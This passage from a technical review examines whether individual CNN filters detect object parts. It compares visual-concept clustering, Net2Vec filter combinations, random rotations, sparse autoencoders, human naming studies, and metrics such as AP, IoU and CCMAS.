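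La Rosa and Gilpin do not compare these part masks with masks drawn by people. Their tests against human masks used datasets labelled with objects, materials and scenery. Running the method on PASCAL-Part would show how well the machine-generated masks of wings and heads can replace annotated ones.

Human ratings don't easily settle whether a filter detects an object or a part either. The researchers asked 100 people to rate descriptions from 1 to 5 for precision, meaning how well the labels matched the highlighted regions in how general or specific they were. For the bird network, descriptions from a conventional segmentation model, which all included "bird" and often nothing else, scored 3.22. Descriptions with parts, colours and species scored 3.27. Raters gave "bird" high marks even where the highlighted regions showed mostly heads or wings, perhaps because they found it hard to reject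 a word that was true of every picture. The raters in Network Dissection's check faced a similar choice when they saw a single label such as "dog", so their approval of object labels doesn't rule out that some of those filters respond mainly to a part.

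## Parts encoded across many filters

Box scoring and Network Dissection can both miss a part that a layer represents only as a pattern across many filters. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that layers must use such patterns to some extent, because a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts to tell apart. For example, AlexNet's layer 5 has 256 filters, while Broden has 1,197 labels.

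Suppose one filter responds to circles and another to dark, matt surfaces. A wheel produces responses of 6 and 8, a dinner plate 10 and 0, and a patch of tarmac 0 and 10. Neither filter is a good wheel detector, because the first responds more strongly to the plate and the second to the tarmac. Only the wheel produces a strong response in both. Pooling the two filters' boxes would not help, since the plate and the tarmac would still rank above the wheel. A wheel detector has to combine the two filters' responses at the same position.

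### From response patterns to visual concepts

Wang and colleagues looked for such patterns by grouping similar responses together, without using part labels. For cars, they proceeded as follows:

1. Crop each car to its annotated box, resize the crop and run it through a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet classification.
2. At 100 random positions per image, record the responses of all 512 filters at the end of the fourth block. Each position gives a list of 512 numbers, or a vector.
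3. Divide each vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1.
4. Group the vectors with K-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats both steps.
5. Merge clusters that are poorly separated.

They call each remaining cluster a visual concept. To use it as a detector, they measure the distance between its centre and the vector at each position of a new image. The smaller the distance, the higher the detection ranks.

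The third step matters because a vector's length depends on how strongly the filters respond overall. In the example above, a wheel in deep shade might produce responses of 1.5 and 2. That is 7.5 from the clear wheel's vector, (6, 8), while the tarmac is only 6.3 away, so the tarmac would rank higher. After normalisation, both wheels become (0.6, 0.8) and the distance between them is zero. The tarmac becomes (0, 1), at a distance of 0.63, and the plate becomes (1, 0), at 0.89.

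For the merging step, the 2017 follow-up by Wang and colleagues gives the measure of separation:

$$\mathrm{DB}(k) = \max_{m \neq k} \frac{\sigma_k + \sigma_m}{\lVert c_k - c_m \rVert}$$

Here $c_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of its vectors around that centre. The value is high if a cluster is spread out and close to another one. The researchers started with as many clusters as the layer has filters and merged them until the values fell below a threshold. This left 176 visual concepts for cars and between 201 and 257 for each of the other five vehicle types.

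A visual concept is closer to an ordinary filter than it may seem. If the response vector $f$ and the centre $c$ both have length 1, then

$$\lVert f - c \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\, f \cdot c$$

so ranking positions by distance gives the same order as ranking them by $f \cdot c$, a weighted sum of the 512 normalised responses. In the 2017 version, Wang and colleagues add such sums to the network as extra units and obtain similar results. A part that is spread over many filters in one layer could therefore have a single unit in the next.

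### How well visual concepts detect parts

Wang and colleagues compared the best visual concept for each part with the best single filter, using the lenient 56-pixel rule for both. On the keypoints, they also scored the linear classifier trained on keypoint labels. The table shows mean APs.

| Vehicle | Keypoints: single filter | Keypoints: visual concept | Keypoints: trained classifier | ImageNetPart: single filter | ImageNetPart: visual concept |
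|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Aeroplane | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Bicycle | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Motorbike | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bus | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Train | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Visual concepts do better than single filters for every vehicle, and a larger pool of candidates doesn't explain this. For cars, the best concept was chosen from 176 and the best filter from 512. But on the keypoints, the concepts close only about a third of the gap between single filters and the trained classifier for cars, and about a seventh for aeroplanes.

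The gain also varies between parts. For a car's rear light, AP rises from 0.19 to 0.36, but for the rear window it falls from 0.30 to 0.27. On ImageNetPart, visual concepts do better than the best single filters for 34 of the 35 car parts. For nine of these parts, visual concepts reach an AP above 0.9, while the single filters reach between 0.68 and 0.87.

Two features of the test favour the concepts. The researchers built a separate set of clusters for each vehicle from cropped images of that vehicle, whereas the network used the same filters for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some of the improvement may come from this specialisation. Clusters of similar responses also suit ImageNetPart's labels, because each label stands for one visual pattern. This may be why the gain for cars is larger on ImageNetPart (0.17) than on the keypoints (0.07).

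### Cluster number, normalisation and viewpoint

Without merging, the mean AP on the car keypoints was 0.40 with 64 clusters, 0.45 with 256 and 0.48 with 512. Even 64 clusters did slightly better than the best of 512 filters. Adding clusters made little difference for wheels, whose AP was 0.93 with 64 clusters and 0.94 with 512, but it raised the AP from 0.29 to 0.53 for headlights and from 0.17 to 0.36 for rear lights. With few clusters, K-means presumably groups these small parts with the bodywork around them. Merging reduced the number of clusters to 176 and the mean AP to 0.45, the same as for 256 unmerged clusters.

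Wang and colleagues found normalisation critical for the clusters, and concluded that the direction of the response vector carries the visual information. Normalisation made almost no difference for single filters. Dividing each filter's response by the length of the whole vector at that position lowered the mean AP from 0.38 to 0.37.

Clustering doesn't solve the viewpoint problem. When the researchers scored each keypoint in its best viewpoint, the mean AP of visual concepts rose by 0.22, from 0.45 to 0.67. Single filters and the trained classifier each gained 0.20. A side-on wheel and an oblique one evidently produce different patterns across the whole layer, which K-means puts in different clusters.

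### One concept, several parts

There are about five times as many visual concepts for cars as car parts in ImageNetPart, so choosing the best concept for each part ignores most of the concepts. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked for the part that each concept detected best. Many concepts had a low AP for every part. One of these responded to both side and front windows, and another to the lower edge of the car where it meets the ground, both at the side and at the front bumper.

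Such a concept scores badly because AP counts detections of any other part as errors. Suppose it finds every instance of three equally common window types and ranks them in random order. For any one type, only a third of the detections are correct, so AP is about 0.33. If all three types count as correct, AP is 1.

The researchers then let each concept match a set of two, three or four parts, and penalized it for any part in the set that it missed. The scores rose considerably, and most concepts did best with one to three parts. Some of the rise is automatic, because a larger set counts more detections as correct. Chance also raises the scores, since 35 car parts form 59,500 possible sets of two to four. The examples of similar-looking windows are more convincing evidence than the size of the increase.

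Most of the concepts that still scored badly responded to background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or railway tracks under trains. Several concepts also responded to the same part, typically to different regions of it. The 2017 paper uses this to build a better detector, in which up to 45 concepts vote for each part. The detector learns where the part usually lies relative to each concept, so a concept for the top of a wheel votes for a wheel centred slightly lower. This offset resembles the shift in box regression, except that the evidence comes from many patterns at once.

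### Learned weights over filters

K-means finds common patterns in the images, which need not match the parts that people name. Fong and Vedaldi start from the labels instead. For each Broden concept, they learn a weight for each filter of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, then test whether the weighted combination does better than a single filter.

They use two tasks. The first is to outline the concept. As in Network Dissection, a filter counts as active where its response is among its highest 0.5 per cent. The predicted mask is then

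$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

where $A_k$ is the feature map of filter $k$, $T_k$ its threshold and $w_k$ its weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the filter is active and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A pixel belongs to the mask if the result exceeds one half, which means that the active filters' weights add up to more than zero. A filter with a negative weight can remove a pixel from the mask.

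The second task is to decide whether the concept appears anywhere in an image. Fong and Vedaldi average each filter's responses over all positions and feed the weighted sum of these averages, plus a constant, into the same function $\sigma$. To compare different numbers of filters, they keep the filters with the largest weights and learn new weights for only those filters. They learn the weights and choose the best single filter on training images, then score both on validation images, so neither score has the advantage that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues gave their filters.

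In layer 5, the combination of all filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 76 per cent of the concepts in the outlining task and 88 per cent in the recognition task. Where it did worse, the concept usually had few training examples or covered less than 1 per cent of the image, and both problems are common among parts.

Outlining worked best with eight filters for parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Scores for parts fell with more than eight filters, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to training becoming less stable with more weights to learn and such small targets. The 256 filters together hold at least as much information about a part as any eight of them, because the other weights could be set to zero. In the recognition task, scores for most types of concept improved up to about 50 filters.

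This training method therefore does best with eight filters, but that number is an uncertain guide to how many filters encode a part. The outlining task also favours combinations because they can produce larger masks. A mask from one filter covers about 0.5 per cent of all positions, and eight filters can together cover up to 4 per cent. For a part that covers 5 per cent of the pixels, this raises the highest possible IoU from 0.1 to 0.8. A single filter with a lower threshold could also cover more of the part, but the comparison didn't include one. The recognition task is fairer in this respect because the classifier with one filter also learns its own weight and constant.

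The weights suggest that single filters still matter. For 82 per cent of the concepts in layer 5, filters that outlined the concept better on their own tended to receive larger positive weights. Some of these filters are used for several concepts. One responds to the torsos of grazing animals and helps to outline sheep, horses and cows.

A single set of weights may also be too simple to represent a part. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, learned separate weights for each image and found that they formed distinct groups, such as one for near cars and another for distant cars. They tested objects, in both convolutional networks and transformers. If parts behave in the same way, one set of weights for "wheel" would fit each view and size of wheel less well than separate sets would.

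### Rotating the layer

If patterns across many filters detect parts better than single filters do, single filters might be no more meaningful than any other direction in the space of responses. Earlier work had suggested this, because the images that most strongly activated a random combination of filters often looked as coherent as those that most strongly activated a single filter.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on layer 5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They treated the 256 responses at each position as a vector $f$ and multiplied it by a random rotation matrix $Q$ to produce 256 new channels. They then labelled the new channels with Network Dissection.

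With only two filters, the effect is easy to follow. Let $a_1$ be the response of a wheel filter and $a_2$ that of a grass filter. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$r_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A wheel with $a_1 = 10$ and grass with $a_2 = 10$ each produce 7.1 in the first channel, which now detects "wheel or grass". No information is lost, because $(r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt{2}$ recovers the wheel filter's response exactly. When 256 filters are mixed this way, the typical weight is about 1/16, so a wheel response of 10 changes each new channel by only about 0.6.

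The rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. The number also dropped clearly in ten repetitions on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on a later set of scenes and one on ImageNet.

The rotation lost no information, since a later layer can undo it by multiplying by the transpose of $Q$. To check whether a network can learn to use the rotated responses, Zhou and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers of a scene-trained AlexNet on top of the convolutional ones. Accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the original responses and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones.

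They also found a likely reason for the earlier impression that random combinations are just as meaningful as individual filters. For heads, the images that most strongly activated a rotated channel looked highly consistent, but the channel's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the original filter's.

The size of the drop may overstate the loss of overlap, because many filters have an IoU not far above 0.04 and even a moderate loss would remove them from the count. The figure of 80 per cent also covers labels of all types, and part filters were a small minority in scene-trained AlexNets. It is strong evidence that the filters are special directions in general, but it doesn't show how many part detectors the rotation removed.

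### Special directions that are not the best ones

The rotation experiment compares filters with random combinations of filters, while Wang and colleagues and Fong and Vedaldi compare them with combinations chosen for a purpose, so both results can be true. Suppose a direction in the 256-dimensional response space separates wheels from everything else as well as any weighted sum can. The cosine of the angle between this direction and a filter measures how closely they match, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match).

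A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.06 with the best direction, and the best of 256 random directions reaches about 0.2. A filter with a cosine of 0.6 would therefore stand out, but it would still be a mediocre wheel detector if the rest of the pattern were needed to tell wheels from plates. A combination that gives most weight to this filter and some to a few others could come much closer to the best direction. This fits the Net2Vec finding that a small number of filters worked best for parts, and the tendency of individually good filters to receive large weights.

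The ReLU is a plausible reason why training favours the filters' own directions. It sets negative values to zero separately for each filter, so a filter can output zero for everything except the pattern it detects. The ReLU applies no separate cut-off to a direction between two filters.

### Information that can be decoded

A classifier trained on part labels can show that a layer contains enough information to find the part. It can't show that the layer has a detector for it. The reason is simple in the case of a weighted sum. For any weights $w$ and any rotation $Q$,

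$$w \cdot f = (Qw) \cdot (Qf)$$

so every classifier for the original responses has an equivalent for the rotated ones, with identical output. The keypoint classifier of Wang and colleagues would reach the same 0.58 if someone rotated the layer beforehand, even if no individual channel then resembled a part detector. The same applies to Net2Vec's recognition task, though its outlining task would change because it applies a threshold to each filter first.

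Visual concepts don't depend on the individual filters. Rotating the feature space leaves all distances between vectors unchanged, so K-means would find the same clusters, with the same AP. Only the scores for single filters would change. The AP of 0.45 for visual concepts on cars is therefore informative about how well the filters align with parts only when compared with the 0.38 for single filters.

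A trained classifier can also use evidence from outside the part. In Net2Vec's recognition task, the learned weights for "wheel" are most similar to those for "headlight", with a cosine of 0.66, followed by those for "car", "bicycle" and "road". A classifier with such weights could label an image as containing a wheel because it shows a car on a road. In the outlining task, where the weights must select the right pixels, the nearest concepts to "wheel" are "bicycle" and "motorbike". The 2017 voting method of Wang and colleagues is designed to use context. A visible wheel adds to the evidence for a front window, and the method can sometimes find the window even when another object covers it.

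Clusters are better evidence than a trained classifier that the layer itself separates a part from its surroundings, because k-means never uses the part labels. A cluster that matches wheels therefore reflects a grouping already present in the responses. A classifier with 512 adjustable weights may find a distinction that has little influence on how the responses group. For car headlights, the classifier reaches 0.76 and the best merged visual concept reaches 0.41, so the layer evidently contains much more information about headlights than its clusters capture.

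### Sparse autoencoders

K-means assigns each position to a single cluster, even where a wheel, a shadow and a kerb all contribute to the response. Sparse autoencoders allow several patterns at once. They are small networks that learn to rebuild a response vector $x$ from a longer list of numbers $z$, most of which are zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

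Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and penalises large values in $z$. Each entry of $z$, called a feature, adds its own pattern of filter responses to the reconstruction. Like visual concepts, these features are learned without part labels.

Sharma (2026) applied the method to ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. The network had first been trained further to distinguish 70 families of aircraft. Its last stage has 768 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, and the autoencoder turned the 768 responses at each position into 8,192 features. Reconstructions from these features accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variance in the test responses.

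Sharma examined the 50 image patches with the highest values for each of the 100 strongest features. Some features matched parts closely enough to name, such as the struts between a biplane's wings and the windows along a fuselage. Airliners and business jets had separate window features. Other features were mixed, such as one that responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 but also to areas around its engines.

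These names, like those that Zeiler and Fergus gave to filters, are based only on the strongest responses. The grid is also coarse, since each position corresponds to a seventh of the image's width. A good reconstruction doesn't show that the features correspond to parts, because an autoencoder can preserve nearly all the information in a layer without dividing it into nameable parts. To compare these features with filters and visual concepts, a researcher could score all three against the same part masks, allowing for the much larger number of features to choose from.

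Vision transformers differ from convolutional networks in that they exchange information between image patches through a mechanism called attention. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the patch responses of two transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. They interpreted the autoencoders' features by examining the patches where each feature had its highest values, then tested these interpretations by changing the features. Some features corresponded to markings on birds.

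In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) scored features using labels for object classes rather than parts. For each DINOv2 feature, they found the smallest group in ImageNet's class hierarchy that contained every class it responded to, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and calculated what share of that group it covered. Of 491,520 features, 479 covered more than 99 per cent of their group, compared with six of 491,520 random directions and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original channels. The original channels therefore showed no advantage over random directions, unlike the filters in the rotation experiment, although the two tests measure different things.

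Olson and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a ResNet, which is convolutional, and used the features to classify ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell from 80.1 to 78.3 per cent for the ResNet and rose from 83.2 to 83.8 per cent for DINOv2. They used one vector for each whole image, so their features cannot locate a part in either kind of network.

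## What people see when they name a filter's stimuli

Part annotations can't show what share of filters detect parts, because a filter may respond to a part that nobody marked. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore asked people to look at each filter's strongest responses and name what they saw.

### The naming task

The researchers paired each of the 256 layer 5 filters of the AlexNet tuned for object detection with each of the 16 object classes from the box-scoring test, which made 4,096 combinations. For each combination, an annotator saw the ten objects in the class with the strongest filter responses. A dark overlay on each picture was more transparent where the response was higher, and a green square marked the peak.

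The annotator then decided whether the highlighted areas covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten pictures. The possible answers were "yes, a semantic part", "yes, background", "yes, something else", "no" and "not sure". If the answer was any form of yes, the annotator typed a name for the concept. Two expert annotators annotated eight classes each.

The seven-out-of-ten rule rejects most accidental matches with small parts. If a filter's ten peaks fell at random on the object, at least seven would land on a part that covers 30 per cent of it about once in a hundred tries. For a part that covers half the object, this would happen about once in six tries.

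### What 7 per cent means

| Answer | Average share of the 256 filters per class | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic part | 7% (18 filters) | wheel, arm, a cat's face |
| Background | 3% | grass, road, sky |
| Something else | 10% | colours, textures, pieces of a part, several parts together |
| No common concept | 78% | |
| Not sure | the remainder, about 2% | |

Most of the "something else" answers were colours and textures, but some were close to object parts. One filter responded to the area between a dog's eyes and nose, and another to birds' legs and beaks.

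The 7 per cent figure is an average over classes, so it does not mean that only 7 per cent of the filters detect parts. Suppose each of the 256 filters detected exactly one part of one class, such as a cat's ear or a bus's wheel, and showed no pattern in the other 15 classes. People would answer "part" for each filter in only one class out of 16, so the average would be 6.25 per cent, slightly lower than AlexNet's, even though every filter detected a part.

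In Gonzalez-Garcia's thesis, 131 of the 256 filters (51 per cent) respond to a part in at least one class. With an average of 18 part filters per class, the annotator named a part in about 288 combinations of filter and class, so each of the 131 filters has a part in 2.2 classes on average. If the 288 combinations had been spread over the filters at random, about 176 filters would have had at least one. The actual number is lower, so a filter with a part in one class is more likely than other filters to have one in another class.

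The 51 per cent figure is generous, because a filter got a part label if annotators saw a part in any one of 16 questions. If they had mistakenly seen a part in 2 per cent of the questions, more than a quarter of the filters that detect no part would have got a part label.

The class-by-class display probably also explains much of the difference from the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues. Their workers found a common theme for about 60 per cent of the filters in each layer, even under a slightly stricter rule, while the annotators here found one in 20 per cent of cases. Zhou and colleagues showed each filter's strongest responses from a collection of 200,000 images, whereas Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues showed the strongest responses within each class, including classes to which the filter hardly responds.

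The same display can make a filter seem more specific than it is. One filter got the label "wheel" for cars, "leg" for cows and "paw" for cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may respond to some higher-order pattern that people are not aware of. A simpler possibility is that it responds to the place where an object meets the ground, which is where all three parts are. Either way, it counts as a part filter in three classes, although someone who saw the cars, cows and cats together might not have found one part to name for all of them. The background filters were more consistent. A filter that responded to grass in one class did so in most classes photographed outdoors.

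### 59 parts by human judgement, 34 by average precision

According to the names the annotators gave, 59 of the 105 parts in PASCAL-Part have a filter, compared with 34 that exceed 30 per cent AP in the box-scoring test.

| | Annotators named the part | Annotators did not name it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP above 30% | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| AP of 30% or less | 35 | 36 | 71 |
| Total | 59 | 46 | 105 |

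Annotators named 71 per cent of the parts that pass the AP test and 49 per cent of those that fail it, so the naming test and the AP test agree only loosely.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the higher human count to the test being easier. A filter has to match a part in only ten pictures per class, rather than in all instances of the part, and the highlighted area doesn't have to fit the part closely. The human test is harder in one respect, because each filter has to match the part without a regressor or other filters.

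### Torso, belly and back

Of the ten parts that pass the AP test but not the human one, four are animal torsos and four are sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus or the front of a car. The other two are the bottle body and the aeroplane stern. The stern's inclusion is odd, because its AP in the same study's table is only 24.4, below the cut-off. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that nearly all the genuine parts among the 34 are confirmed, since a vehicle's side is a viewpoint rather than a part.

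For the torsos, the annotators typed more local names such as "back" and "belly". The same filter can fit both descriptions. Suppose it always peaks in the middle of a cow's underside. The annotator sees a bright patch there and types "belly". In the box test, the filter still scores well as a torso detector, because the AP depends on the box predicted from that peak, and the regressor learns to make the box torso-sized.

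The high layer 1 scores for torsos and bottle bodies already made AP doubtful evidence of filters for those parts, and the names annotators gave the filters' stimuli add to the doubt. The annotators, who had no regressor to enlarge the highlighted area, named a bottle's base, neck, shoulder and finish (the rim around its mouth), but did not name its body for any filter.

How finely the annotators divide an object also depends on the display. An overlay that highlights only the strongest responses usually shows a patch smaller than a torso, which encourages annotators to name a small part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues interpret the names as a sign that the network favours localised parts, but the naming task cannot separate this tendency from the effect of the overlay.

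The human count also depends on the rule for matching names to labels. If "belly" and "back" were accepted as evidence for "torso", the four torsos would be counted as confirmed parts, raising the 24 to 28 and the 59 to 63.

### Parts that nobody had annotated

The annotators also named parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label for the class in question. The researchers count 29 of these, but their published list has 28. Five are bicycle parts, mostly from the wheel (the frame, hub, spokes, tyre and tube), and four are bottle parts. "Belly" appears for birds, cows, horses and sheep. Others include the grille and fender of a car, an aeroplane's nose and the soil in a plant pot.

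Asking people was worthwhile because a score based on PASCAL-Part would have missed all these parts. They increase the number of parts found but don't show that the network divides objects differently from the dataset. A spoke filter and a wheel filter may be the same filter under two names, because the annotator had to choose one level of detail for each set of pictures.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suspect that many of the new parts emerge because of their distinctive shapes. An aeroplane's nose resembles a cone, a car's fender a semicircle and a motorbike's rim a circle, while car grilles and train windows have a grid pattern. If so, some of these filters may detect shapes or textures that coincide with a part within one class. An annotator could label a grid filter "grille" among cars and "window" among trains. Showing the annotator both classes at once would be a simple test.

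### What the ten strongest responses leave out

A filter can pass the human test easily and still be a poor detector. Suppose a class has 200 car doors, a filter's ten highest-ranked boxes all fit doors, and every later box is wrong. The filter's AP is 10 / 200, or 5 per cent, even though all ten boxes the annotator sees show doors.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes the problem more generally. Judging only a unit's strongest responses measures the share of them that fit the label, but leaves out images that fit the label and produce no strong response. The paper calls this share recall because it treats the label as a prediction of when the unit responds. In box scoring, where the filter is the detector, the same share would be precision.

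Their example has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds strongly to the dogs and the cat. The labels "pet" and "animal" both fit those three images, so both get a perfect score when only those images are counted. IoU over all six images is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

To test this on real units, they took labels that described the units well and either removed each label from a random half of its images or added it to as many new, randomly chosen images as it already had. Removing the label lowered the score for nearly 99 per cent of the units, but adding it never lowered the score. Ratings of the strongest responses can therefore show that a label is too narrow, but not that it is too broad.

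Part names are often too broad. If a filter responds only to wheels viewed from the side, all ten pictures show wheels and the annotator types "wheel". The annotator can't tell from these pictures that the filter misses wheels viewed at other angles. The 59 parts are best understood as parts that cause some filter's strongest responses within a class, which is a weaker claim than that the filter responds to the part whenever it appears.

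### How reliably people name filters

Each of the two annotators in the 2016 experiment also annotated one class from the other's half to check their agreement. They chose the same one of the five answers for 79 per cent of these 512 questions. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call this high, but two people answering independently with the average frequencies in the table would agree about 62 per cent of the time, because "no" was by far the most common answer. The annotators' agreement was therefore 17 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 38. This is a rough figure, since the two shared classes may differ from the average. The 79 per cent also doesn't measure whether the annotators typed the same names, and the results for 14 of the 16 classes each depend on one person's judgement.

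Later studies used more people. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three workers each wrote a sentence about a unit's strongest responses. The units came from seven networks. Agreement between workers varied by network, and the paper notes that some networks have clearer examples than others. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had five people name the responsive areas in photographs of 12 bird species. They could recognise a concept in a significant fraction of the images, but individuals differed.

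People find it easier to accept a name for a filter than to come up with the same name themselves. Bau and colleagues showed human-written phrases to a second group of raters, who accepted 91 per cent of the phrases for layer 5 and between 76 and 83 per cent of those for the lower layers. These figures cover only filters whose phrases earlier raters had approved.

People make mistakes even when giving a yes-or-no judgement about one image. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) chose five units with unambiguous concepts, such as "lizard", and had nine online workers judge each of 300 images per unit. About 13 per cent of the answers were wrong. In a set of 1,000 images with ten lizards, a worker with this error rate would correctly mark about nine of the lizards and wrongly mark about 129 other images. Such errors matter less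 when people name a common theme in ten pictures, but checking that name across a whole dataset is much harder.

The same study attempted that check for 100 random units in the last block of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, using names from five automatic methods. For each name, workers judged 90 images. The researchers selected these images using the unit's responses and an image-text model's estimate of where the concept appeared, then weighted the answers to estimate the correlation between the name and the unit's response over all images. For the ResNet-50, the mean correlation was between 0.12 and 0.21, depending on the method and on how the researchers combined the answers. Rating errors may have lowered these values, and human-written names might do better. The best method was the only one designed to describe the full range of responses rather than mainly the strongest.

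Whether a name is accepted can also depend on small differences in wording. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) tested automatically generated labels on further images, counting a unit as active if its response reached 80 per cent of its maximum. Only about 21 per cent of "sideboard" images activated one unit in one test, and 22 per cent in another. The researchers accepted the label "buffet", which can mean the same piece of furniture, because it was accurate enough.

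Despite these problems, researchers still commonly show people the images that produce the strongest responses. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) again used the top ten images, with ratings from 1 to 5, and acknowledged that it isn't clear which images raters should see. Adding images with medium and weak responses would reveal some of the filters that match a part only in their strongest responses. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did not include such images, so their experiment can't show how many of the 131 filters would keep their part labels.

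## Which measures of part detection can be trusted

Depending on the measure, the filters of one AlexNet layer detect 34, 59 or 71 of the 105 parts in PASCAL-Part. The counts differ because average precision, human naming and instance coverage penalise different errors. A measure of part detection should fall when a filter misses instances of the part or responds to something else. Readers also need to know what an unrelated filter would score, since a score of 0.3 may be far above chance for one part and close to chance for another.

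### Two invented filters

Suppose 200 of 10,000 image patches show a wheel. A narrow filter responds to 20 of the wheels and to two other patches. A broad filter responds to 180 of the wheels and to 420 other patches. For comparison, a third filter responds to every patch, with a strength unrelated to whether the patch shows a wheel.

The F1 score and IoU both take account of false responses and misses. If $TP$ is the number of wheels a filter responds to, $FP$ the number of other patches it responds to and $FN$ the number of wheels it misses, then

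$$\mathrm{F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

AP also depends on the order of the responses. We assume that the narrow filter's two errors are its weakest responses, and that wheels make up 30% of the broad filter's responses at every strength.

| Measure | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Responds to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision among the ten strongest responses | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
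| Recall | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| IoU | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| AP | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The narrow filter has the highest precision among its strongest responses, although it misses 180 wheels. The third filter has the highest recall, even though it carries no information about wheels. The broad filter has the highest F1, IoU and AP, but none of these scores is high.

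F1 and IoU always rank filters in the same order, because F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). Reporting both therefore adds no information, but converting IoU to F1 helps in judging a low IoU. Freiesleben objects that even the best filters shown for Network Dissection have an IoU of about 0.3, which he reads as a match of only 30 per cent. This corresponds to an F1 of 0.46, the score of a filter whose precision and recall are both 46 per cent.

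AP can separate filters with the same F1 and IoU. If the broad filter responded more strongly to its 180 wheels than to the 420 other patches, its AP would rise from 0.27 to 0.90, while its F1 and IoU would stay the same. A higher threshold would then remove the errors and keep the wheels.

### One unit, conflicting scores

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on the same units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then recorded the responses of 233 filters in layer 5 and nearly 5,000 units in the first two fully connected layers. Their measures of how selective a unit is for an object class included:

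- **Precision:** the largest share of any one class among the 60 images with the strongest responses.
- **Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS):** $(\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}) / (\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A})$, where $\mu_A$ is the mean response to class $A$ and $\mu_{\neg A}$ the mean response to all other images.
- **Recall at perfect precision:** the share of a class's images that rank above every image of any other class.
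- **Maximum informedness:** the highest value, over all classes and thresholds, of recall plus specificity minus 1. Specificity is the share of other images that stay below the threshold.

In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Recall at perfect precision did not exceed 0.08 in any layer. The correlation between precision and CCMAS was only 0.38.

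One unit in the first fully connected layer illustrates the conflict. Of the 60 images with the strongest responses, 59 show Monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. But the collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, so the unit finds only 5 per cent of them at this threshold, and 72 produce no response. Informedness is highest (0.82) at a lower threshold, where the unit finds at least 82 per cent of the Monarchs, but almost all the images above that threshold show something else. The unit resembles the narrow filter at the high threshold and a much worse version of the broad filter at the low one.

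Gale and colleagues report that, for every unit they examined, at least 96 per cent of the images above the threshold of maximum informedness came from other classes. They call this share the false-alarm rate, but that term usually means the share of images from other classes that are above the threshold.

The difference matters because each class makes up only about one image in a thousand. A unit that responds to 95 per cent of a class and 5 per cent of everything else has an informedness of 0.90. In this collection it would respond to about 685 images of the class and 36,000 others, so 98 per cent of its responses would be wrong. The high error shares are therefore due to the rarity of each class as well as poor selectivity.

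CCMAS can mislead because many units don't respond to most images. If a single image of a class produces a response and every other image produces none, CCMAS is 1, its maximum. One unit had a CCMAS of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among its strongest responses, making up 14 per cent of them.

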